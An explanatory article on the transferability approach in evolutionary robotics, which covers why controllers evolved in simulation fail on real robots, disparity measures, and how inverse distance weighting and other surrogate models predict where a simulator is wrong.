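# The transferability approach: steering robot evolution away from behaviors that work only in simulation

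## Why controllers evolved in simulation fail on real robots

The transferability approach is a method for automatically designing robot controllers, the programs or sets of numbers that drive a robot's motors. It belongs to evolutionary robotics, which produces controllers, and sometimes robot bodies, through random variation and selection, as in biological evolution. Most of that work takes place in simulation, and controllers that do well in a simulator often do badly on the physical robot. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2010) proposed the approach to address this problem in *Crossing the reality gap in evolutionary robotics by promoting transferable controllers*. They leave the simulator unchanged, run a few controllers on the real robot, use the results to learn where the simulator is inaccurate, and steer the search towards controllers for which it is roughly accurate.

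### How evolution produces a controller

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidate controllers, often a few dozen, and usually starts with random ones. In the loop described in the review article *Evolutionary robotics*, the algorithm runs each candidate for a while on a real or simulated robot and computes a score, called fitness, from what the robot did. It then uses the scores to select parents and makes a new population from altered copies of them. Mutation randomly changes some of the numbers in a copy, and crossover combines parts of two parents. The process repeats with each new population until the experimenters reach a set number of evaluations or find a good enough controller.

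An early experiment with a small wheeled robot called Khepera gives a concrete case. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, put the robot, 55 mm across and 70 g in weight, into a looping corridor of about 80 by 50 cm and evolved a controller that would drive around it without touching the walls. The controller was a small neural network, in effect a list of connection weights between eight proximity sensors and two wheel motors. At each step they scored the robot by

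Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the wheels, Δv the difference between the two wheels' speeds, and i the reading of the most active proximity sensor, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The first factor rewards speed, the second driving straight, the third keeping away from walls. Because the formula multiplies them, a robot that spins on the spot at full speed earns nothing: its wheels turn in opposite directions, Δv reaches 1, and the second factor is zero. To make the next population, the algorithm copied high-scoring controllers more often than low-scoring ones and gave each weight a one-in-five chance of shifting by a random amount of up to 0.5.

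The method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing why a controller scored well, so it works for neural networks whose inner workings nobody can read. But without that knowledge, each change is made blindly. Many changes make the controller worse, and the only way to find out is to run it, so the method needs many trials.

### The price of doing it on hardware

Floreano and Mondada ran the whole evolutionary process on the physical robot. Each controller performed 80 actions of 0.3 seconds. Between controllers, the wheels turned at random speeds for 5 seconds so that no controller inherited a good starting position, which brought each evaluation to 29 seconds. With 80 controllers in the population, a generation took about 39 minutes, and 100 generations took 65 hours for 8,000 evaluations. The best controllers were close to optimal by about the fiftieth generation. Because evolution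 is random, one run is weak evidence. Floreano and Mondada averaged their curves over three runs, or roughly 195 hours of driving for one of the simplest tasks in mobile robotics.

In a follow-up experiment, the robot had to find its way back to a battery charger, and evolution took ten days even though the battery and charger were simulated. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada estimate that real charging times would have extended this to roughly six years. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, puts a typical run at hundreds of thousands of evaluations, and Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, put it at millions. At 29 seconds each, a million evaluations would keep a Khepera driving continuously for about eleven months.

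Evolving controllers on a physical robot is hard for reasons besides time. A person or a device has to measure the robot's fitness, return it to its starting point and keep it powered. Bad controllers also crash the robot, and early populations consist mostly of bad controllers. Khepera survived weeks of driving into walls because its designers had made it small, simple and sturdy. Floreano and Mondada thought that most robots of the day would break down under such treatment. A legged robot with a motor in every joint is much easier to damage.

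A simulator avoids these difficulties because it has no parts to wear out, copies of it can run side by side, and it can run faster than real time. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for the Khepera robot in simulation. Each run had 1,000 evaluations, and each evaluation consisted of two trials of 20 simulated seconds. The trials alone would have taken about eleven hours on the real robot, but a run took about 40 minutes on their workstation. These advantages help explain why most published work in the field uses simulated robots.

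### What the search finds in a simulator

A simulator computes how each part of a robot moves in small time steps. Jakobi pointed out that a simulator always models only part of the real world, and models that part inaccurately. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) name two weaknesses in simulations of legged robots. Simulators handle slipping between the foot and the ground poorly, and they are unreliable for fast gaits in which the robot is off balance much of the time, because small errors grow quickly in an unstable system.

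Simulator errors do limited harm when engineers simulate a few designs of their own. As Mouret and colleagues observe, most engineers know roughly where their tools are unreliable and avoid designs that depend on those places. An evolutionary algorithm selects controllers only by their fitness scores. If one random controller in a thousand triggers an error that raises its fitness, it leaves more offspring, some of which trigger the error more strongly, and after enough generations the population may consist almost entirely of controllers that exploit the error. A simulator that is accurate for nearly every possible controller can therefore still be wrong about the one evolution selects.

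Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report that simulated robots commonly "explode," meaning that the joints that should hold the body together give way and the main body shoots off at high speed. If fitness is the distance covered, such a robot scores very well. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis also mention unrealistic jumps, and Mouret and colleagues describe simulated robots that hit the ground and leap up from it in a way no real robot could.

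*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects many anecdotes of this kind. In one, Karl Sims evolved virtual swimming creatures in a simulator that at first used the Euler method, the simplest way to compute motion. At each short time step, the simulator moved the body as if its current velocity would stay constant until the next step. This worked well for typical motion, but the creatures evolved to exploit the cases where it did not.

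The energy of a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring should stay constant. In a simulator that uses the Euler method with steps of a thousandth of a second, it grows by about 4% each second if the weight bounces once a second, and about fiftyfold each second if it bounces ten times a second. Anything that moves fast enough in such a simulator gains energy that has no physical source, so a search that rewards speed will tend to find controllers that exploit this error.

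Subtle exploits of the simulation cause more trouble than absurd-looking ones because nobody notices them on the screen. In one set of runs, Jakobi and colleagues left all noise out of their Khepera simulation. One resulting controller scored well by circling the room indefinitely, turning exactly ninety degrees each time. A physical robot never responds in exactly the same way twice, so its turns were slightly off and it drifted from the circuit. It then hit objects because the controller did not use the sensors on one side.

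Too much noise in simulation also caused failures. One lamp-seeking controller, evolved with twice the noise of the real sensors, relied on random fluctuations in the sensor readings to move forward when it faced the light squarely. On the real robot the fluctuations were too small, and it jittered from side to side.

### The reality gap

Researchers call the loss of performance when a controller optimized in simulation runs on a physical robot the reality gap. In experiments by Mouret and colleagues, a four-legged robot covered, on average, less than a third of the distance it covered in simulation. The gap affects any optimization method that relies on a simulator, though evolutionary roboticists have worried about it longer than most researchers. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it a "near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on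 real ones.

That was too pessimistic, at least for simple robots. Every controller that Jakobi and colleagues tested behaved at least somewhat as it had in simulation, though how closely varied. They also said that the Khepera robot is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots, so applying their result to legged robots requires further evidence. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis tried three physics engines over the years, found none notably more accurate than the others, and encountered the reality gap with all of them.

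Researchers don't fully agree on what it means to cross the gap. Jakobi (1997) held that a controller crosses it if it reliably does its task on the real robot, even if it behaves differently than it did in simulation. A robot meant to avoid obstacles, for example, can take a different route and still succeed. The transferability approach depends on a stricter comparison of the robot's behavior with the simulator's prediction.

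### Three families of remedy

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux sort the remedies into three families. The first optimizes directly on the robot, as Floreano and Mondada did, which is slow and wears the robot down. The second stays in simulation and tries to make the simulator either more accurate or harder to exploit. More accurate simulators are slower, and Mouret and colleagues note that simulating a fluid can take longer than watching the real one. Adding noise takes less computation, and Jakobi and colleagues had some success with it. They scored how closely real behavior matched simulated behavior, and obstacle-avoiding controllers averaged 8 out of 10 with realistic noise, 6.2 with none and 6.8 with double the realistic amount. The scores were subjective, and each average covers five controllers. Jakobi later proposed adding so much random variation to everything the simulator models badly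 that no controller could rely on it. Mouret and colleagues object that he gave no general method for choosing what to make noisy and by how much, and that the choice is hard for walking robots. The third family runs the search in simulation and occasionally pauses it for a test on the physical robot.

The transferability approach combines simulation and robot tests in this last way, but it uses the tests to learn which behaviors to avoid, while other such methods use them to correct the simulator. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux presented it in July 2010 at GECCO, the main conference on evolutionary computation, in Portland, Oregon. Their full account, *The Transferability Approach*, was printed in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation* in 2013, though some citations give 2012.

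The 2010 paper on the transferability approach suggested that the gap between simulation and reality comes mainly from a conflict between two goals, high fitness in simulation and behavior that carries over to the robot. It argued that they conflict because the controllers with the highest simulated fitness often rely on phenomena that are simulated badly. If that is right, the simulator doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to be accurate for some good controllers, and the search has to favor those controllers even when others have higher simulated fitness. Only tests can show whether such controllers exist for a given robot, task and simulator.

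### Two borrowed tools

One of the two general ideas the method takes from optimization is the surrogate model. This is a function that is quick to compute, fitted to a few slow measurements and used to estimate the others. Suppose a walking robot covers 20 cm per second when it takes one step a second and 30 cm when it takes two. A straight line through those two points gives an estimate of 25 cm per second for one and a half steps, so nobody has to run the robot at that rate. The estimate may be wrong. If the feet begin to slip at 1.4 steps per second, the line will not reflect it until someone takes a measurement in that region. Koos and colleagues build a surrogate model of the disagreement between simulator and robot, whereas engineers often build one of the fitness.

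The Pareto front deals with goals that pull against each other. Take four train tickets, of which the buyer wants the fastest and the cheapest:

| Ticket | Journey | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | €80 |
| B | 3 hours | €50 |
| C | 4 hours | €60 |
| D | 5 hours | €30 |

For someone who cares only about speed and price, B is better than C because it is both faster and cheaper. None of A, B and D beats another on both objectives, since in any pair one is faster and the other is cheaper. These three form the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on one objective without losing on another. An evolutionary algorithm can search for a whole front at once by comparing candidates this way instead of adding the objectives into a single score. Nobody then has to decide in advance how many euros an hour is worth, or how much simulated speed to give up for a robot that behaves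 as predicted.

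## What counts as a behavior that transfers

The transferability approach rates each controller on how well it does its task in simulation and on how closely the real robot's behavior matches the simulated behavior. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux call this match transferability, and it can be high even if the behavior is useless. They compute its opposite, disparity, which is the difference between simulated and real behavior.

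Other researchers had compared simulation and reality more loosely. Jakobi reports that Miglino, Lund and Nolfi compared a controller's fitness in simulation with its fitness on the robot. His own criterion was that the real robot does its job, which he likened to firing a shotgun at a barn door from five paces, where the shot hits even if the aim is a metre off.

Jakobi's criterion is the natural one for someone who just wants a working robot, but the transferability approach needs a stricter one because it keeps relying on the simulator. If the robot moves as it did in simulation, its simulated fitness predicts its real fitness well, and the search can use that prediction. If the robot succeeds by moving differently, the simulator's prediction was right by luck and may be wrong for the next, slightly altered controller.

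### The transferability function

Mouret and colleagues describe a transferability function, which takes a description of a controller and returns a score for how well simulation matches reality when that controller drives the robot. The function covers the whole search space of controllers that evolution could produce, the great majority of which will never run on hardware. Nobody can write the function down in advance, and each test on the robot gives its value for only one controller, so the method has to estimate the rest.

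The definition doesn't specify what the description should contain, so it could be the controller's parameters. The controller of the four-legged robot in their experiments has only two parameters, each between 0 and 1, so its transferability function is defined on a square, and they could draw it after thousands of robot runs. A neural network is harder to describe this way because it may have many weights, or a number of weights that changes during evolution, and a small change in one weight can alter the behavior completely.

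The description can also be the behavior that the simulator has computed. The function then predicts whether a robot that behaves this way in simulation will do something similar in reality. For example, some simulated robots hit the ground and leap into the air. If the description includes the height of the body over time, one rule covers all of them: a robot that rises above a certain height in simulation will not do so in reality. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) add in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* that most people can guess from watching a simulation whether a behavior will work on a real robot, but would find it much harder if they saw only the parameters.

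Because the score depends only on a description of the controller's behavior, two controllers with the same description get the same score, even if the robot follows one faithfully and falls over with the other. This can happen more often when the description contains fewer numbers.

The other open choice is what should match between simulation and reality. For a legged robot, Mouret and colleagues mention the distance covered, the path of the body, the angle of every joint at each moment, and the pattern of feet touching the ground. They think the best measure depends heavily on the task and the simulator. They tried two measures on their four-legged robot, the difference in distance covered and the difference between the paths, and drew a map for each. The maps were broadly similar. One group of gaits that scored well in simulation did not transfer, and a large part of another group did.

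For a six-legged robot that has to learn to walk again after damage, Koos and colleagues described each behavior in detail, recording for each leg and time step a 1 if the leg touches the ground in simulation and a 0 if it doesn't. They compared simulation with the robot using only the absolute difference in forward displacement after three seconds. They call this difference a transferability score and write of maximizing it, but zero is a perfect match, so it works like a disparity and smaller is better.

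### The two disparity formulas

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, in their journal paper, use one formula for each of their two robots. The first robot is a small wheeled one that drives through a T-shaped maze. They record its position at 150 time steps in simulation and at the same 150 steps in reality. Apart from a constant factor, which is the same for every controller and so doesn't affect their order, the disparity is

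D* = Σ (xS − xR)² / (mean xS × mean xR) + Σ (yS − yR)² / (mean yS × mean yR)

Here xS and yS are the robot's coordinates in simulation at a given step, and xR and yR are its coordinates in reality at the same step. Σ adds up the squared differences over all 150 steps. Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out and gives large errors much more weight, so one 10 cm gap adds as much as twenty-five 2 cm gaps. Each sum is divided by the average coordinate in simulation times the average coordinate in reality. The asterisk marks a value measured on the robot, not a predicted one.

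The second robot is the four-legged walker, and its formula has a single term, taken over 200 samples of the run:

D* = Σ (dS − dR)² / (mean dS × mean dR)

where dS and dR are the robot's distances from the origin, the point where it starts, in simulation and in reality.

Suppose that the simulated robot is 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm from its start at four successive moments, while the real one slows down and is 10, 15, 20 and 25 cm away. The differences are 0, 5, 10 and 15 cm, and their squares add up to 350. The average distance is 25 cm in simulation and 17.5 cm in reality, and their product is 437.5. The disparity is 350 / 437.5 = 0.8.

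The division removes the units, so the result is the same in millimetres. It also makes the score relative to the distance walked. If both robots had walked about ten times as far, with the same gaps of 0, 5, 10 and 15 cm between them, the disparity would have been about 0.006. The disparity becomes very large when the simulated robot walks but the real one barely moves. If the real robot got stuck 1 cm from its start while the simulated one walked its 40 cm, the average real distance in the denominator would be 1 cm and the disparity would be about 112.

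Dividing by the averages causes two problems. If a robot doesn't move in either simulation or reality, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so a separate rule has to count this as a perfect match. The wheeled robot's score also depends on where the coordinates start. If x is zero in the middle of a corridor, a robot that weaves from side to side could have an average x close to zero, or a positive average in simulation and a negative one in reality, and its score would become huge or negative. The origin therefore needs to be off to one side, such as at a corner of the maze. The walking robot's formula avoids this second problem because it uses distance from the origin, which is never negative.

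### A robot that walks the wrong way

The walking robot's formula has a different weakness, which is that it does not detect errors that change only the direction of travel. Suppose the simulated robot walks straight ahead and the real one, under the same controller, walks just as fast to the left. Both are equally far from the start at every moment, so the disparity is zero. It would also be zero if the real robot walked backward. This follows from the formula and is not an experimental result.

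In a summary of the work, Mouret and colleagues describe a different measure for the same robot, the sum of the squared distances between corresponding points of the two three-dimensional paths. This measure does detect a wrong direction, as does the comparison of forward displacement that Koos and colleagues used for a six-legged robot. The table applies all three measures to the example's simulated robot, which walks 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm straight ahead, and assumes that body height is the same in simulation and reality.

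| What the real robot does | Distance-from-origin formula | Difference in final forward displacement | Squared distances between paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down: 10, 15, 20, 25 cm ahead | 0.8 | 15 cm | 350 cm² |
| Starts slowly and catches up: 5, 10, 25, 40 cm ahead | 0.3 | 0 cm | 150 cm² |
| Keeps pace but goes left: 10, 20, 30, 40 cm | 0 | 40 cm | 6,000 cm² |

The distance-from-origin formula gives the turning robot the best score of the three, while the other two measures give it the worst. Comparing only the final displacement doesn't account for the slow start.

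Turning is a realistic error for a legged robot. Koos and colleagues tested their six-legged robot's standard gait with five kinds of damage, and in three of them the robot made about a quarter turn within three seconds. Even with gaits that worked, the first step often pointed the robot in a new direction because the legs started in the middle of their cycle. After that, it walked mostly straight.

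That last observation is also a reason to leave direction out. If one badly simulated first step swings the robot by 30 degrees and everything after it matches, comparing whole paths would rate the gait as transferring badly, even though the simulator got almost all of it right. Direction hardly matters for a robot that only has to get far from where it started, but it matters a great deal for one that has to reach a door, and the distance-from-origin formula would be a poor choice there. The method uses the simulated robot's final heading to help predict disparity, but the disparity it predicts still ignores direction.

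The formula also does not account for how the legs move. If the simulated robot trots and the real one drags itself along at the same speed, the two distances are equal and the disparity is zero. Only a comparison of joint angles or foot contacts would show the difference. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux ran an experiment to compare several ways of measuring disparity.

### Transferability, success and robustness

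A controller can transfer perfectly and still be useless. If the robot takes the same short step and falls over in both simulation and reality, the disparity is close to zero. Such controllers are easy to find, and a search for low disparity alone could yield mostly robots that barely move, so fitness has to remain an objective as well.

A behavior can also keep its fitness in reality without transferring well by this measure. Suppose that a wheeled robot reaches the correct arm of the maze in both simulation and reality, but drives down the middle of the corridor in simulation and weaves from wall to wall in reality. Its real fitness is as good as its simulated fitness, so Jakobi would say that it had crossed the reality gap, but its disparity is well above zero. Disparity also doesn't distinguish a robot that does better in reality from one that does worse, because both formulas give the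 same result if simulation and reality are swapped.

Low disparity is useful because, together with high simulated fitness, it implies high real fitness. For the six-legged robot, Koos and colleagues measured both fitness and disparity as forward distances, so real fitness is at least simulated fitness minus disparity. A gait that covers 60 cm in simulation with a disparity of 10 cm covers between 50 and 70 cm in reality. With the path formulas, the link between disparity and real fitness is weaker and holds only to the extent that fitness depends on the movements the formula compares.

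Robustness is a separate property. In *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Pinville, Koos and colleagues (2011) define a controller's ability to generalize as its total fitness over a set of contexts, which are versions of the task that differ in starting position, room size and so on. Robustness is the special case in which the contexts differ only slightly, as when the sensors get a little noisier or the robot starts a few centimetres away. Generalization also includes large changes, such as a room twice the size.

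Transferability compares a controller's behavior in simulation with its behavior in reality, and one context is enough to measure it. Robustness is measured across several contexts, which can all be simulated. A controller that drives correctly from one starting point and crashes from every other, in simulation and in reality alike, is fragile but transfers perfectly. Conversely, Jakobi noted that controllers that constantly correct themselves from sensor feedback cope well with inaccurate simulators. A robot with such a controller may always reach its goal but take a different path on every run, which makes it robust but gives it a high disparity between simulated and real behavior. In their wheeled-robot experiment, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux found that transferable controllers were not robust to variations in the simulation.

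Transferability and generalization share a structure. Pinville and colleagues require an ideal controller to have the best possible fitness across the contexts used during evolution and to do about as well, on average, in new contexts. A controller that performs equally badly everywhere would meet the second condition but not the first, just as one that falls over in both simulation and reality has low disparity.

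Transferability is also easily confused with the simulator's overall accuracy. It describes one controller in one simulator, while accuracy covers everything the simulator might have to simulate. Changing the simulator can change a controller's disparity even though the physical robot behaves exactly as before. The approach can therefore work with a simulator that is inaccurate overall, as long as some good controllers transfer.

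In an extreme case, Koos and colleagues kept using a simulation of the intact six-legged robot after the real one had lost a leg. They argued that many gaits would still work much the same in both. Gaits that keep the broken leg off the ground, or that are closer to crawling than walking, give similar results whether or not the leg is whole.

### Measuring the robot from outside

All of these measures require a record of what the real robot did. Mouret and colleagues tracked the four-legged robot with a motion capture system, external equipment that follows its position in three dimensions. The robot could instead estimate its movement from its own sensors.

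Koos and colleagues measured how far the six-legged robot walked in three seconds of its standard gait, using both motion capture and an on-board camera that records depth as well as color. A program estimated the robot's movement from the camera images by simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). With the robot intact, motion capture gave 78 cm and the on-board estimate was 75 cm. With a middle leg missing, the figures were 15 cm and 4 cm, and with a middle leg and a front leg missing, 10 cm and 16 cm. The on-board estimates were good enough to show that the robot was damaged, but the largest error, 11 cm, was bigger than the 10 cm that Koos and colleagues set as their threshold for a transferable gait.

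They therefore recorded the final performance of every gait with motion capture, so that errors in the on-board measurements would not affect their results. The same concern applies to disparity, because if the robot's own sensors measure the real behavior, the score combines the simulator's errors with the sensors' errors. A gait that the simulator predicted perfectly can then look like a mismatch because it shakes the camera.

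During learning, however, Koos and colleagues gave the robot only its on-board estimates, because a robot working on its own has nothing else. When they ran a simpler method that searched only for the largest measured distance, it sometimes found gaits that made the SLAM program greatly overestimate how far the robot had gone. The transferability approach gave those gaits a bad score, because the measured distance was far from the simulated one. Koos and colleagues call this a "credibility check" on the sensors. It fails only when the sensor's error happens to cancel the simulator's, for example when a gait falls 10 cm short of its simulated distance and the camera overestimates by the same 10 cm.

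## Predicting the mismatch from a few robot tests

For the four-legged robot, Mouret and colleagues evolved a population of 40 controllers over 200 generations but allowed about ten runs on the hardware, so they could measure the disparity between simulation and reality for only about ten of some 8,000 simulated controllers. The method estimates the other disparities by comparing how controllers behave in simulation. If two controllers make the simulated robot behave in much the same way, the simulator is probably wrong about both by a similar amount, so testing one on the robot provides evidence about the other.

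### Measuring how alike two behaviors are

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux describe each simulated behavior with a few numbers, called behavioral features. They use six for the wheeled robot in the maze and three for the walking robot: the distance it covers, the average height of its body during the run, and the direction it faces at the end. The simulator already computes the robot's movement to score its fitness, so the features take almost no extra computation, and none of them requires the real robot.

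Features come in different units, so the method normalizes them, or puts them on a common scale, before it compares two behaviors. In an invented example, one gait covers 120 cm with the body 12 cm above the ground on average and ends up facing 10 degrees to the left. Another covers 90 cm at an average height of 11 cm and ends up facing 46 degrees to the left. The raw differences are 30, 1 and 36, so without normalization height would hardly count, even though a centimetre of body height can separate a walk from a series of hops. If distances vary over a range of 150 cm, heights over 10 cm and headings over 180 degrees, dividing each difference by its range gives 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The behavioral distance between the two gaits is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.3.

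Behavioral distance compares two controllers in simulation, while disparity compares one controller's behavior in simulation with its behavior in reality. The method can compute as many behavioral distances as needed, and it uses them to estimate disparities that would take too many robot tests to measure.

Parameters are a poor guide to a controller's behavior, though comparing them would be more direct. Swapping two neurons in the middle layer of a neural network, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the robot's behavior. The four-legged robot's two parameters set how far the legs swing and the posture they swing around. When the swing is zero, the robot holds a pose whatever the posture parameter is, so two controllers at opposite edges of the parameter square both go nowhere, and both leave little room for simulation error. Mouret and colleagues point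 out more generally that the relation between parameters and transferability may be very nonlinear, which would make it hard to learn from a handful of tests.

### Inverse distance weighting

To turn measured disparities into predicted ones, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux use inverse distance weighting, a method for filling in values between measured points. The prediction is an average of all the disparities measured so far, in which tests of similar behaviors count for more. For a controller c that has never run on the robot, the predicted disparity is

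D̂(c) = [ Σ D*(cᵢ) / d(c, cᵢ)² ] / [ Σ 1 / d(c, cᵢ)² ]

where the cᵢ are the tested controllers, D*(cᵢ) is the disparity measured for each, and d(c, cᵢ) is the behavioral distance between c and that tested controller. Both sums run over all the tests. Because the formula squares the distance, a test twice as far away counts a quarter as much. For a controller that has already run on the robot, the distance is zero and the formula breaks down, so the prediction is simply the measured value.

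Suppose the experimenters have tested two controllers. One is at distance 0.1 from the new controller and had a disparity of 0.2, a good match. The other is at distance 0.3 and had a disparity of 5, a bad match. The near test gets a weight of 1/0.1² = 100 and the far one gets 1/0.3² = 11.1. The weighted sum is 100 × 0.2 + 11.1 × 5 = 75.6, and dividing it by the total weight of 111.1 gives a predicted disparity of about 0.68. If the bad match were the near one instead, the weighted sum would be 11.1 × 0.2 + 100 × 5 = 502.2 and the prediction would be about 4.5.

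In the first case, the prediction is more than three times the good test's disparity, even though the good test has nine times the weight of the bad one, because the prediction averages a quantity that has no upper limit. If the real robot had got stuck in the far test, with a disparity of 112 as in the earlier example of a robot that stops 1 cm from its start, the prediction would be about 11.4. One very bad test can raise the predictions for controllers a long way from it.

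Since the prediction is a weighted average, it always lies between the lowest and highest measured disparities. An untested controller may have a lower disparity than any measured so far, but only a robot test can reveal this. With a single test, every controller gets the same prediction, so the estimates can't guide the search until there are at least two tests. For a behavior far from everything tested, the weights become nearly equal and the prediction approaches the plain average of the measured disparities.

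Inverse distance weighting also treats near-duplicate tests as independent evidence. For a controller halfway between a good test (disparity 0.2) and a bad one (disparity 5), the prediction is 2.6. If the experimenters then test two more controllers almost identical to the bad one, the prediction rises to 3.8, even though the new tests add almost no information. The method avoids most of this problem by not testing controllers that resemble earlier ones.

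### Kriging and other ways to fill the gaps

The best-known alternative is Kriging, which mining geologists developed to map the concentration of an ore from a few core samples. Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, adapted it to engineering problems where each measurement is slow, such as a car crash simulation that takes twenty hours. Kriging also relies on the idea that nearby points have similar values, but it estimates from the data how quickly that similarity fades. For an input with a difference of Δ between two points, the correlation between their values is

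exp(−θ × Δᵖ)

and with several inputs the terms θ × Δᵖ add up inside the brackets. The number θ expresses how much the input matters, and p expresses how smoothly the value changes with it. With p = 2 and a difference of 0.5, the correlation is 0.78 if θ is 1 and 0.37 if θ is 4. Each input has its own θ and p. The fitting procedure chooses the values that make the measurements most probable.

Kriging addresses several weaknesses of inverse distance weighting. It accounts for correlations between the tested points, so near-duplicates don't count double. It can also learn which features matter, whereas ordinary distance treats all features alike. Suppose transferability depends entirely on body height and not on heading. A tested gait that differs from the new one by 0.6 in heading but has the same height then predicts the new gait's transferability perfectly, while one that differs by 0.3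 in height predicts it poorly. Inverse distance weighting gives the second gait four times the weight of the first. Kriging also attaches an error estimate to each prediction, which is zero at a tested point and grows with distance from the tests.

Kriging needs a lot of data. In the version that Jones and colleagues describe, a problem with k inputs has 2k + 2 numbers to estimate, which makes eight for the walking robot's three features and fourteen for the maze's six. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux preferred inverse distance weighting partly because Kriging needs at least 1 + 2k starting tests, or seven for the walking robot and thirteen for the wheeled one. With only about ten tests available, the walking robot would use seven for preliminary measurements, most of them run on controllers from before the search had found anything good. Inverse distance weighting has no parameters to fit and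 gives an estimate from the first test.

Radial basis functions are another common choice. They put a bump at each tested point, with heights chosen so that the sum of the bumps passes through the measurements. Someone has to choose the width of the bumps, and a few tests give little basis for that choice. The sum can also be negative, which is impossible for a disparity because nothing can match better than perfectly. If the good test and the bad test from the example are 0.4 apart on a single feature, and the bumps are bell-shaped and fall to 37% of their height at that distance, the predicted disparity is about −0.9 at a point 0.2 from the good test, on the side away from the bad one. A search for low disparity would favor that point. In their plain form, radial basis functions also drop to zero far from all tests, so they predict a perfect match for any behavior unlike those tested. The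 negative values and the drop to zero can both be fixed, but the fixes add more choices.

Mouret and colleagues defend inverse distance weighting only as "simple and efficient enough," and say that any other regression or interpolation method could replace it. The group replaced it when they moved to the damaged six-legged robot. For that robot, Koos and colleagues used the record of leg contacts in simulation as the input. The controller sends a new command every 30 milliseconds, so a three-second run has about 100 steps, and one input per leg at each step makes about 600 inputs. By the 1 + 2n rule, Kriging would need about 1,200 starting tests.

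They chose a linear support vector machine, a learning method that copes well with many inputs. Its prediction is a constant plus a coefficient for each leg at each moment that leg is on the ground. If the robot has a broken leg, training can raise that leg's coefficients, so that gaits that put weight on it get a high predicted disparity. Inverse distance weighting can't isolate one leg, because it uses only the overall distance between two gaits.

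### Why predict disparity instead of fitness

The transferability approach uses a surrogate model to predict the simulator's errors, not the distance the real robot covers. Mouret and colleagues concede that this may seem counterintuitive and inefficient. One of their reasons for it is that a model of distance built from a few tests will also have errors, and a search that relies on it will run into a reality gap just as it does with a simulator.

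Their other reason is that fitness is probably harder to learn. A model that predicts from a robot's parameters how far it will walk would have to contain the laws that govern jointed bodies. No learning algorithm is likely to discover those laws from a few runs of a robot, and the simulator already contains them. The simulator's failures, by contrast, may follow a simple pattern. If it is wrong only about fast leg movements, a single threshold on leg frequency is enough to flag the gaits it gets wrong.

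Suppose, as an invented example, that the experimenters have tested three gaits on the robot, each of which walked as far as the simulator predicted, and the best covered 100 cm. The search then produces a new gait that covers 120 cm in simulation. A model of fitness based on inverse distance weighting can't predict more than 100 cm, because it averages the measured distances. A model of disparity predicts zero, since all three tests matched the simulation, so the search can accept the simulator's 120 cm. The tests have shown only that the simulator is reliable for gaits of this kind, while the simulator predicts how far each gait walks. However, if the new gait exceeds 100 cm in simulation through some simulator error that none of the tests triggered, the prediction of zero disparity is wrong, and the search will favor the gait because of the error.

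The argument about difficulty is weaker than it looks because the two models it compares differ in both inputs and outputs. One predicts fitness from a controller's parameters, and the other predicts disparity from simulated behavior. A model of real fitness could take the simulated features as inputs, including the simulated distance, and would then also benefit from the simulator's physics. With enough tests, it could learn that real distance is roughly simulated distance for low-bodied gaits and far less for high ones. With ten tests, it would have to learn from scratch how the two distances are related, whereas the disparity model starts by assuming they are equal and only needs to learn where that fails.

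Real fitness is also not always a complicated function. Mouret and colleagues mapped fitness over the four-legged robot's two parameters and found four main peaks in simulation but only one important peak in reality, although the real map was noisier. Surrogate models of fitness, even with Kriging, still did worse than the transferability approach on that robot, which gives the argument some experimental support.

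### Someone has to choose the features

The main objection to predicting disparity this way is that a person has to choose the features. The prediction can be accurate only if the features differ between behaviors that transfer and behaviors that don't. Leg frequency, for instance, would be useless for the four-legged robot, since its controller makes every joint cycle once a second. Average body height can reveal leaping, but not feet that slip in simulation and grip in reality.

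Adding every feature that might matter doesn't solve this, because irrelevant features increase the distance between similar behaviors. Inverse distance weighting treats all features equally, so each irrelevant feature dilutes the useful ones. The experimenter therefore needs some idea in advance of where the simulator is likely to fail, even though the robot tests are supposed to reveal this.

Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gave no general method for using noise, but they give none for choosing features either. Their problem is milder, because the experimenter needs to know less in advance. Jakobi's experimenter has to decide how large each error could be, while someone who includes body height as a feature only has to suspect that height matters. The robot tests then show which heights go with a bad match between simulation and robot, and how bad it is.

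The 600 yes-or-no leg-contact values used for the six-legged robot preserve far more of a gait than the four-legged robot's three features, so they leave more of the feature selection to the learning algorithm. The decision to use contacts was still made by hand. Koos and colleagues picked them because biologists and roboticists have long described gaits that way. A contact pattern would not help with a wheeled robot.

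### Which controller to test next

In the journal paper, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux use the diversity threshold to select controllers for robot tests. At each generation, the algorithm computes the behavioral distance from every controller in the population to every controller tested so far. A controller qualifies for a test if its distance from all of them exceeds the threshold. The algorithm picks one qualifying controller at random, runs it on the robot, and adds the measured disparity to the data for all later predictions. If no controller qualifies, the algorithm runs no test in that generation.

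Testing a controller that closely resembles one already tested would mostly confirm the existing prediction. For a controller unlike any tested so far, the prediction is little more than an average of the earlier measurements, so a test can change it a great deal. Jones and colleagues handle the same problem by using Kriging's error estimate. They combine how good a point is predicted to be with how uncertain the prediction is, and measure where the expected gain is largest. Inverse distance weighting provides no error estimate, so the diversity threshold is a yes-or-no rule based on distance alone.

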